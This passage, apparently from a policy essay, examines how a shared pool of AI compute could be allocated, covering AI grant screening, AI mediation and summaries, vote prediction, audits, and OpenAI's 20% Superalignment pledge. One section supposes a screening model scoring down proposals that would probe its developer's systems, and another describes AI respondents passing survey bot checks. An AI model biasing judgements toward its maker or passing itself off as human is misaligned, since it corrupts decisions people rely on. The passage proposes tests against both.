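The model's scores were nearly as close to a reviewer's as another reviewer's would have been, though this is a low standard. They were much further from the panel's scores, but panel members had seen the reviewers' scores before giving their own, which probably made them agree more. The model also saw only two sections of each application. It had to run on a sealed computer for confidentiality, which ruled out the largest models. Today's best models might well do better. Thelwall and colleagues suggest using AI to find the weakest proposals or to replace one human reviewer, but not to replace the final panel.

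Planting faults in proposals gives a clearer test, because researchers know the right answer. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, damaged six real engineering and computing proposals in 42 ways each, for example by inflating the budget or removing an explanation. The model they tested usually detected when a proposal did not fit the funding call, but mostly missed unclear writing. Reviewing section by section worked best. A "council" of five AI personas, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, used far more computing and did no better than a single pass. Experienced reviewers found most of the comments valid but too concerned with compliance. Six proposals are weak evidence about other fields.

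The Spanish foundation la Caixa already uses AI to screen applications for health research, with people checking the rejections. In one round described in *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the system flagged 122 of 714 applications as unlikely to succeed. Two human reviewers reinstated 46 of these. The foundation rejected the other 76 and sent 638 to specialists, who funded 34. So the AI saved the specialists about 11% of their work, and the reviewers overruled more than a third of its flags. If the 76 had been as good as the average application, three or four of them would have won funding. Nobody can tell how many actually would have, because no specialist reviewed them.

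A British network called CRANE went further and let AI alone reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call funded by UKRI (Times Higher Education, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). After academics protested, CRANE agreed to reassess every application, which cancelled out the time saved (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026). UKRI's own plan is more careful because it will first run AI on old applications and compare the results with the decisions people made.

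That comparison can show whether AI would repeat past decisions, but not whether those decisions were right. La Caixa trained its system on applications that had succeeded before. If applicants use AI to make their proposals resemble past winners, and funders use AI to look for that resemblance, each will reinforce the other. An organiser could guard against this by having people review a random sample of the proposals the AI rejects, and giving compute to a few of those proposals.

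### Predicting the public's shortlist

Screening for a public vote is a different problem because the aim is to find projects that voters will like. Zambrano and colleagues tested AI screening on six votes in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw. Asking a model to pick the most popular projects worked hardly better than choosing at random. Asking it to estimate each project's votes, using results from the city's previous vote, worked much better. The best method for each city and year ordered 70% to 78% of project pairs correctly.

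That is still not good enough to cut the ballot drastically. In Toulouse, 72 of 183 projects won in 2024, and the model that did best on this measure would have had to shortlist 140 to include every winner. Officials had also already screened these projects, so the test is weaker evidence of how well a model would sort the original ideas. Predictions from past votes also favour proposals similar to previous winners. If a compute pool had funded cancer research last year, cancer proposals would rank near the top again, even if the old project had already answered the question.

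### Stretching a few human judgements

Deep Funding, a scheme for paying open-source developers in the Ethereum community, uses AI to extend a small number of human judgements to a larger set of projects. Vitalik Buterin, who co-invented quadratic funding, described the idea in *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (2025). Anyone can submit a model that estimates how much credit each project deserves. A human jury compares a small random sample of projects, and the models that best match the jury's answers determine how the money is divided.

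With 300 projects there are 44,850 possible pairs. A jury that compared 500 of them would cover about 1%, and the models would fill in the rest. Suppose the jury says that one project deserves four times as much as another. A model that awards w₁ and w₂ can be scored by its error,

(ln(w₁/w₂) − ln 4)²

A model that awards 300 and 100 GPU-years has an error of 0.08, and one that awards 250 and 150 has an error of 0.77. The first model therefore gets more influence, provided it does as well on the other pairs.

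Because the sample is random and the jury's answers stay secret until the models have been submitted, submitters have a reason to predict careful human judgement on every project. This makes better use of scarce reviewers than asking them to skim hundreds of proposals. But the jury's judgement must be sound, because if jurors favour famous institutions, the winning models will apply that bias to all 300 projects. It is also harder to compare cancer research with AI safety than to compare two Ethereum code libraries, because jurors may disagree about values, leaving no single judgement for a model to learn.

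### Informing and moderating a discussion

An assembly dividing a compute pool has to learn a lot quickly. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Weinberg expects AI to help by explaining technical documents in plain language, checking facts and translating. A member could ask an AI system at any time what 250 GPU-years of computing could accomplish. But if the system adapts its explanations to each person, members may end up arguing from different facts. Publishing every question and answer to the whole assembly would reduce that risk and let experts correct mistakes.

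Translation could matter most for a global assembly. At the Global Assembly on climate in 2021, speakers paused for interpreters, organisers could not translate all the learning materials, and English speakers had easier access to information. Machine translation is fast and cheap, but it works worst in languages with little digital text, and people who speak those languages are already the hardest to include in such assemblies.

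The best-known test of AI as a mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It worked in four steps:

1. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose the one with the best combined ranking.
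3. Members criticised the chosen statement in writing.
4. The system produced revised statements, and members chose between them.

More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The result held up in an online assembly that matched the British population. However, the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, and group members never spoke to one another. Agreeing on a statement is easier than dividing a budget. All 100 people in the example pool would accept "We should invest in research that protects the public", but that would not settle how to divide the money.

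Later work has applied AI to real conflicts and pursued other goals. Konya and colleagues (2025) used AI and repeated online voting with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders to produce joint statements that at least 84% on each side supported. Peacebuilders are unusually willing to look for agreement, so this result doesn't show that the method would work with everyone.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz, Procaccia and colleagues) proposes a short list of statements that represents people proportionally, rather than a single consensus. With five statements for 100 people, any 20 who share a view are guaranteed a statement that reflects it. The 25 safety supporters would be guaranteed one, but the 15 crop supporters would not. With seven statements, a group of 15 is large enough, so the length of the list can determine whether crop research is included.

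### Summaries that lose people

AI can also summarise far more opinions than any staff could read. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, about 8,000 residents commented and voted on 3,940 ideas in an online town hall, and language models wrote the report. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land.

Weinberg warns that summaries tend to drop uncommon views and make people sound more united than they were. If 200 of 10,000 comments raise one neighbourhood's worries about a transport plan, the summary may list them only as "community impact". If the comments are in several languages, it may adopt the majority's framing. In a consultation on allocating compute, requests from 200 farmers for work on one crop disease could be reduced to "science and health", and neither the farmers nor the organisers would easily notice.

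Weinberg proposes showing participants how the system classified their comments, letting them object, and testing whether AI summaries keep dissenting views as well as human summaries do. A summary that failed would be disqualified. That seems right, but many public bodies lack the staff to run such a test, and it has no recognised standard. Most of Weinberg's examples of lost views are hypothetical, so it is unclear how often current models make these mistakes.

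### Models that vote for people

If models could predict what people want, an organiser could take the views of a million people into account without asking them. Zambrano and colleagues cite a study of Brazilian government proposals in which models correctly predicted 68% to 77% of individuals' choices between two options, compared with 50% for random guessing. Predictions for whole groups are usually more accurate because some individual errors cancel out.

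Prediction errors do not always cancel out. A model that guessed "medicine" for everyone in the example pool would be right about 60 people and would leave the other 40 people's choices out of the count. A model that was right about 70% of each group, and spread its mistakes evenly over the other goals, would count 48 supporters of medicine, 29 of AI safety and 23 of crops. A proportional division would then give medicine 120 GPU-years too few and crops 83 too many. The second model is right about more people, but both models would get the division badly wrong.

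Models also represent some groups worse than others. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. People over 65 and widowed people were among the worst represented, and telling a model to answer as a member of a group did not remove the mismatch. Those models are obsolete, and newer ones may be better. An organiser would have to check how well a model represents the people concerned on the question being decided, which means asking a sample of them anyway.

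A model that acts as a voter's delegate is easier to defend than one that guesses what the voter wants. It could interview the voter about their priorities, read all the proposals, then suggest a ballot and explain it. The voter could change the ballot before it counted. This might help greatly with proposals that few people can judge, such as those on protein folding. But if most voters used the same model and accepted its suggestions unread, its errors could decide the vote.

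### Voters who do not exist

A fake voter used to need a person to answer questions convincingly. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the standard checks for inattentive or automated answers, for about five cents per survey. At that price, questions and writing tasks don't protect a pool in which one vote can direct thousands of dollars of compute.

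AI can also give fake donors a plausible history and varied opinions, which weakens the methods Gitcoin used to find accounts that behaved alike. Even without deception, people can use AI to flood the earlier stages of a decision. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists petitions, letters to officials and comments at planning meetings among the things AI has made easy to produce in bulk.

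Official identity checks still work, because AI cannot get onto a population register by generating text. Brazil used the government's single log-in for its 2023 national planning consultation. According to Sousa and colleagues, about 1.5 million people took part, and only a small fraction of more than 8,200 proposals needed moderation. But an identity check shows only that a real person owns the account, not whether that person or an AI agent filled in the ballot. For a worldwide pool without a common register, a lottery may be safer than an open vote, because the organisers can meet the few people they draw.

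### AI companies as judges in their own case

Allocating a pool of compute creates a conflict of interest that allocating a city budget does not. The company that supplies the AI for screening or summaries may also want some of the compute, or may have donated it. It may prefer research that makes AI more useful over research that finds faults in its products. Weinberg notes that a few AI laboratories and civic technology firms control most of the tools for large-scale deliberation. Anthropic's interviews with Claude users show how these roles can overlap, since the company's own model sorted the answers.

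Even a modest bias could matter and be very hard to detect. Suppose a model used to screen proposals gives those that would look for faults in its developer's systems scores that are half a standard deviation too low. If the top tenth of all proposals win, an average proposal of this kind would have less than a 4% chance of winning, instead of 10%. With ten such proposals, the chance that none wins would be about 68% under the biased model and about 35% under an unbiased one, so a single round in which none won would not prove that the model was biased.

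There is some evidence that models favour AI-written text. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between products, scientific papers and films using descriptions written by people or by AI. The models chose the items with AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did. In a grant competition, this bias would help applicants who used AI. The study does not show that a model would give more compute to AI research or to its maker, and none of the studies of AI reviewing, shortlisting or mediation described here tested for that.

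An organiser could test whether a model favours its supplier before using it to assess real proposals. The organiser could submit two versions of the same proposal, one aimed at faults in the supplier's models and the other at faults in a rival's, and treat any consistent difference in scores as a warning. Using models from several companies would also help, though they might share a bias in favour of AI in general. To check for that, the organiser could ask each model to divide 1,000 GPU-years between medicine, AI safety and crops, and compare the answers with those of an assembly that had deliberated without AI.

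## How can the mechanisms be combined and the result enforced?

Specialists can spot a hopeless cancer proposal, but they have no special authority on whether cancer matters more than crops. Citizens can weigh the two problems but often can't tell a good proposal from a bad one. The obvious response is to combine the methods, as a Swiss arts committee has done for several years.

### Winterthur's Kultur Komitee

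The Kultur Komitee has let residents of Winterthur hand out cultural grants since 2019. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes its 2023–24 round. The organisers posted 300 invitations and 37 people (12%) accepted, compared with the 2.5% who were willing and able to attend the Swiss assembly on AI. The committee's rate may have been higher because it had money to give away.

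In September 2023 the members agreed on goals and criteria. An open call brought in 134 proposals, of which 56 reached the shortlist. In March, members used an online ballot to mark the proposals they approved of, and on April 13, 35 members met to decide the grants.

Group discussions tend to favour projects that nobody minds much over ones that a few people want badly. To counter this, the organisers used the online votes to sort members with similar tastes into six small groups, so that each group could work out its case. Members then moved into mixed groups.

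Members allocated half the budget with an algorithm, the Method of Equal Shares, and the rest through discussion. They chose that split using a screen that let them vary the algorithm's share and see which projects it would fund. The algorithm selected 18 projects, and members chose another 17 through discussion. Grants ranged from CHF 2,500 to CHF 30,000 and totaled CHF 381,500.

Yang and Bachmann helped to design these methods. Their case study is good evidence that ordinary residents can use a fairly complicated procedure, but it has no comparison group, so it doesn't show that they chose better concerts.

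The half-and-half split was easy because the grants were small. The algorithm's half came to roughly 5,000 francs per member, so six members who liked the same project could pay for even the largest grant. In the example pool, the same split would give each person 5 GPU-years. The 60 medical supporters would have 300, enough for the dementia project or the antibiotics project. The safety supporters would have 125 of the 250 their project needs, and the crop supporters 75 of the 150 theirs needs.

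That leaves 700 GPU-years to allocate through discussion, which is exactly enough for the other 300-GPU-year medical project plus either cancer or both safety testing and crop disease. Equal Shares guaranteed the minorities their projects when it covered the whole pool, but if it covers only half, those projects would depend on the majority's goodwill.

### Patients, clinicians and research questions

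The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative founded in 2004, combines lay and professional judgement about what medical research should address. It brings together patients, carers and clinicians concerned with a particular condition and asks them which questions researchers should answer.

A survey collects questions from anyone affected. Staff group similar ones and remove those that existing research has already answered. A second survey shortens the list, and a workshop of patients, carers and clinicians ranks what remains and agrees on a top ten. Researchers who don't treat patients can advise but not vote. The resulting lists have often emphasized drugs less than researchers do, so who asks the questions does seem to matter.

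A compute pool could copy the Alliance's check for questions that already have answers, which few voters or assembly members could do themselves. But the Alliance works within one condition at a time, where all the participants want the same illness treated, so it doesn't have to weigh asthma against crop failure. It also doesn't fund the research, so funders can ignore its top ten. The process usually takes more than a year, which would be a long time to spend on a list of AI projects.

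### Matching methods to tasks

One Project has published a table of mechanisms and the decisions each suits. The right-hand column below applies it to a compute pool.

| Mechanism | One Project's recommended use | Possible task in a compute pool |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Setting goals when values conflict and the stakes are high | Dividing compute between goals, listing forbidden uses |
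| Participatory budgeting | Allocation where the people affected can judge the priorities | Choosing small projects that voters can understand |
| Delegated voting | Particular topics, or quick decisions, that people entrust to a representative | Deciding when to release an emergency reserve |
| Referendum | Ratifying what a deliberative process has produced | Approving the assembly's division |
| Expert panel | Carrying out democratically chosen goals, assessing risks | Checking costs and ranking projects |
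| Talks between interested organisations | International coordination | Setting up a pool shared by several countries |

The list does not include quadratic funding. One Project gives examples of successful assemblies and participatory budgets, but no evidence that each mechanism does its assigned task better than the others would.

Having assemblies set goals and experts choose projects is still sensible, but it isn't the only arrangement that works. In Winterthur, the members set the criteria and also chose the projects, which they could do because a layperson can form a reasonable view of a concert.

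A sensible division depends on what the projects need, so the specialists have to estimate those needs before the assembly meets and judge the full proposals afterwards. Publishing the early estimates and letting applicants challenge them would limit the specialists' power over the goals.

The owner can hand over more power at some stages than at others. Ovadya and colleagues point out that one organisation can place different decisions at different levels of their scale, and can make a decision binding for a limited time, such as two years. For example, an owner might accept the assembly's shares as binding for three years but keep the right to veto individual projects, but only for security reasons.

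### An annual cycle for 1,000 GPU-years

The cycle below is an illustration with invented dates and numbers. It keeps the five large projects from the example pool and adds some small ones.

| Date | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2027 | Pool staff | Invite one-page outlines and publish an estimate of the compute each project needs |
| April–May | Assembly of 100 residents | Divide the pool and list forbidden uses, for three years |
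| June–July | Researchers | Submit three-page proposals |
| August–September | Specialists | Remove weak proposals and rank the rest, marking near-ties |
| October | Appeal panel | Hears appeals before anyone has won |
| November 1 | Pool staff | Draw lots in public to settle the near-ties |
| November 8–21 | The public | Vote on small projects |
| January 1, 2028 | Winners | Start using the chips |
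| July 2028 | Outside auditor | Compares the usage logs with the shares |
| January 2029 | The same assembly | Reviews the first year |

Suppose the organisers keep 50 GPU-years for emergencies and 100 for the public vote. Dividing the other 850 by headcount would give medicine 510, AI safety 212.5 and crops 127.5. The staff estimate that the safety and crop projects could not run on those amounts, so the assembly settles on 450 for medicine, 250 for safety and 150 for crops.

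Medical supporters give up 60 GPU-years in this compromise. They would get about the same back in the public vote, because Equal Shares would let 60% of voters direct 60 of the 100 GPU-years. A small matching fund could replace the vote, but if everyone gave a dollar, it would split those 100 GPU-years roughly 81, 14 and 5. Equal Shares is the safer choice unless the organisers particularly want to learn how strongly people feel.

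Medicine's 450 GPU-years can cover only one of its three large projects. If the specialists can't choose among them, the draw gives each a one-in-three chance. Picking the cancer project would leave 50 GPU-years for smaller medical projects, while picking dementia or antibiotics would leave 150.

The reserve and the public vote leave the assembly less compute to allocate. If the assembly had divided all 1,000 GPU-years as 600, 250 and 150, the dementia and antibiotics projects could both have run. A pool of this size may be too small for both a reserve and a public vote.

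Chip time can't be stored, so a reserve of 50 GPU-years means keeping 50 chips available all year. Until they are needed, the chips can run short jobs that the manager can interrupt. If an epidemic starts on July 1, only 25 GPU-years of the reserve are left. The assembly would decide in advance the conditions for using the reserve, and the manager would publish the reasons for each use.

Those short jobs also help with the cycle's slowness, its worst fault. A researcher who has an idea in August 2027 will have missed the deadline and would wait until January 2029 for a full award, about as long as in Canada. Small trials on the reserve chips, approved within two weeks as in the American NAIRR pilot, would at least let the work begin. After the first year, the assembly's division still applies, so staff could also start the project stage later and shorten it.

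Applicants could appeal against a factual error in their cost estimate, an undeclared conflict of interest or a misreading of the forbidden uses, but not against the specialists' scientific judgement. An outside engineer, a reviewer from another field and a former assembly member would hear the appeal. They would finish before the draw, so a successful appellant would join it and nobody would have to give back an award.

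### What goes wrong without each step

Without the assembly, the shares would depend on who applied. The five large projects request 1,000 GPU-years for medicine, 250 for safety and 150 for crops. If staff scaled these requests down to fit 850, medicine would get 607, safety 152 and crops 91, and neither the safety group nor the crop group could run its project. If a second cancer team applied, their shares would shrink further, even though nobody's values had changed.

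Removing the early cost estimates would do similar damage, because the assembly would probably divide compute by headcount and leave the 340 GPU-years it gave to safety and crops unused. Without specialist review, unworkable proposals would enter the draw, and if they made up half of it, half of the awards would go to projects that could not succeed.

The lottery matters less to the quality of the results, because chance already strongly affects reviewers' scores near the cutoff. Without appeals, the safety team could lose its place because of a mistaken cost estimate, as it did in the earlier public vote example.

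The public vote is the easiest step to drop. It covers only a tenth of the pool, costs money to publicise and may attract few voters. The best reason to keep it is that the public can support something the assembly never considered. An organiser who doubts this will happen should return the 100 GPU-years to the main goals.

If nobody checks the figures, every other step can work perfectly and the compute may still not arrive.

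### OpenAI's 20% promise

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised that over four years it would devote to this problem a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date".

Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount in the company's quarterly budgets, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets.

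The sources were anonymous, and one disagreed with the others about when the trouble began, but they agreed on the main point. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had also said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

One source also told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% in each year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. For a company with 10,000 GPUs, 20% is 2,000 GPU-years each year and 5% is 500.

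The words "secured to date" matter even more, because they tie the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it acquired later. OpenAI's spending on compute has roughly tripled every year. If its compute grew at the same rate, the promised amount would fall from 20% of the total to 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full and still have been using less than 1% of its compute on the problem by 2026.

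Senator Schatz's office (2024) released a letter asking whether OpenAI planned to honour the commitment. According to NDTV, the company replied that it did, and said it had always meant the 20% to cover safety work across the company, not one team. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated this on social media. The original announcement partly supports this reading, because it said that many teams would contribute. But it also tied the compute to aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety.

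Without usage figures and a definition of what counts, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI broke the promise or kept a looser version of it. A checkable promise would have been something like "at least 2,000 H100-years in each calendar year, on projects that an outside panel has classed as alignment research, with a published audit".

### Logs, reports and audits

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a format for this kind of reporting. They want it mainly to slow down AI development, but most of it would suit a compute pool too. It has four steps:

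1. The company logs every job on its chips, recording who ran it, the chip type, the time and the GPU-hours. For research jobs it also records the code and data. It keeps no transcripts for customers whose contracts rule them out.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit, sorts the jobs into categories with a mixture of AI and human judgement, and estimates how much compute stood idle.
3. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it has not counted as capabilities research.
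4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

A sample of 30 is more likely to include misplaced compute than its size suggests. Dean and Larsen would draw it in proportion to compute, so large projects are more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute in the sampled categories is in the wrong place, the chance that 30 draws include some of it is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If only 2% is misplaced, the chance is 45% for one report but almost 100% over a year of fortnightly reports. Someone still has to recognise the mistake from the description.

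Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that an auditor must confirm both that the compute it can see was used as the company claims and that there is no further compute it can't see. The second task is much harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include installing special hardware and building a data centre that all sides trust. This is encouraging, but it means the strongest checks don't exist yet.

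Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to withstand a company under strong pressure to mislead. They estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, but say they have little confidence in any particular detail. If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, the error is larger than the 4% that their hypothetical company spends on research outside capabilities. An audit could then detect a fall in capabilities research from 64% to 20%, but not a rise in safety research from 4% to 6%.

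A pool that gives compute to outsiders is easier to check than a company's internal spending, because the recipients can log the hours they receive. If a donor has promised 1,000 GPU-years and the recipients' logs add up to 900, they can tell that the pool is 100 short without inspecting the rest of the company. A full audit is needed only to find out whether the donor has cut its own medical or safety research in response.

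The contract has to specify the type of chip. Under Canada's conversion rates, one H100 is equivalent to about three A100s, so 1,000 A100-years would be worth only about 328 H100-years. The safety project would then need most of the pool.

It also has to deal with unused time. Suppose the safety team starts nine weeks late and leaves about 43 of its 250 GPU-years unused. Taking that time away as a penalty would make the project fail, and the pool can't save it for later. The manager could instead lend it to a medical project that is ready to run faster, and have that project give back the same amount in the autumn. If a team never catches up, its remaining time should go to the next project under the same goal, and to other goals only if none is ready. Otherwise every delay would change the division that the assembly chose.

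Outside checks on AI companies are beginning. Anthropic has published its own compute shares and wants independent evaluators to monitor such figures. It plans to give them about as much access as its internal risk assessors have. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will work inside the company to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The arrangements include secure working space on site, a way to settle disputes and rules on conflicts of interest, which an auditor of compute would also need.

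### What counts as safety research?

Even perfect logs show only what ran on the chips, so someone still has to decide how to classify it. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August on new checks that OpenAI had introduced after pausing some of its training. If a 20% overhead applied to all of the company's compute, monitoring would take 20 out of every 120 chip-hours, or 17%. A company that counted monitoring as safety work could come close to a 20% pledge without doing any more alignment research. Dean and Larsen avoid this problem by putting misuse monitors in a separate category.

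Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capabilities work such that restricting the work it covers would slow AI progress, even if companies relabel or reorganise what they do. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even when they disagree about how useful it is. They don't worry much about work that uses little compute, since it hardly affects the total. If their definition proves too hard to apply, they would drop some of the exceptions for narrow safety work or product development and count that work as capabilities work.

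That caution makes sense for a cap on capabilities research, but less so for a compute pool. A strict definition could exclude projects from the pool that make models both safer and more useful, even though an assembly that voted for safety may well have wanted them.

The pool's other boundaries can cause the same problem. Suppose a hospital requests 100 GPU-years from the safety share to make its diagnostic AI more reliable. If the panel agrees that this is safety research, only 150 GPU-years remain for the large safety project, which then can't run. If the panel calls it medicine, the hospital's request competes with cancer and dementia research.

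The assembly could reduce such disputes by discussing a dozen borderline examples when it sets the shares, and saying which ones each share is meant to cover. A small panel would then classify each proposal before the specialists rank it, and publish its reasons so that similar cases get similar treatment. If a proposal clearly serves two goals, the panel could count half of its compute against each goal's share. The boundary would still be imprecise, but applicants would know roughly where it was before they wrote their proposals, and the assembly could move it at the yearly review.

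### Public, donated and compulsory compute

How much of this anyone can enforce depends mainly on who owns the chips.

| | Public computer | Donated compute | Compute set aside by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the obligation | The owner's rules and budget | A contract or trust | A statute |
| Who keeps the logs | The computing centre | The donor | The company |
| If too little compute arrives | Public audit, political pressure, sometimes a court case | Damages, if the contract provides for them | Fines or other legal penalties |
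| Biggest weakness | A new government can change the rules | The donor need not renew | Companies can dispute the definitions and the total |

The assembly's decision is easiest to enforce on public computers. The centre that runs them already records every job, converts usage between types of chip in places such as Canada, and can stop a project that breaks the rules. It has no customers to put first and no rivals to hide its research from. It could enter the assembly's shares directly into the software that schedules jobs. The remaining danger is that a minister who dislikes the result can usually overrule it or cut the budget.

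Whether a promise of donated compute can be enforced depends almost entirely on what the donor signs. A public statement like OpenAI's gives nobody a clear right to the chips. A contract can require the donor to pay the market rent for any shortfall, so that the pool can rent chips elsewhere. At $3 per GPU-hour, 100 missing GPU-years would come to about $2.6 million. This remedy fails if the gift was access to a model that the donor doesn't sell, since the pool could not buy a replacement. Donors will also resist harsh terms, and an organiser who insists on them may end up with no pool.

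Only a law can bind an unwilling company, and it needs the most checking. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, then moving to financial disclosures or regulations with real penalties for false reports. Executives who face liability would have a strong reason to make sure their staff were giving them correct figures.

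The wording of the law affects how much the auditor's errors matter. If a company uses 100,000 GPU-years and the auditor's estimate of the total is off by 6%, a duty to hand over 1% comes to between 940 and 1,060 GPU-years. That range is tolerable, and the recipients can check how much they receive. A duty to spend at least 5% on safety research inside the company would be far harder to enforce, because the company would do the work, keep the logs and help decide what counts as safety research.

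Governments also have ways to enforce the result without a new law. One Project lists control over the supply of chips, public shareholdings, lawsuits, local agreements about data centres, and conditions on subsidies and bailouts. A company that wants public money or land for a data centre could agree to supply a pool in return. It would sign to get the money or land, and the government would have a reason to check that it supplied the pool.

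OpenAI's restructuring shows that a regulator can negotiate binding terms too. Under the company's agreements with state attorneys general, only its nonprofit can appoint its directors. The nonprofit can also remove them, and its safety committee can halt a model's release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, cites the committee chair's testimony that the committee had used its authority to delay releases. The agreements don't cover compute shares, but attorneys general who secured the power to halt a release could plausibly have asked for 1,000 GPU-years as well.
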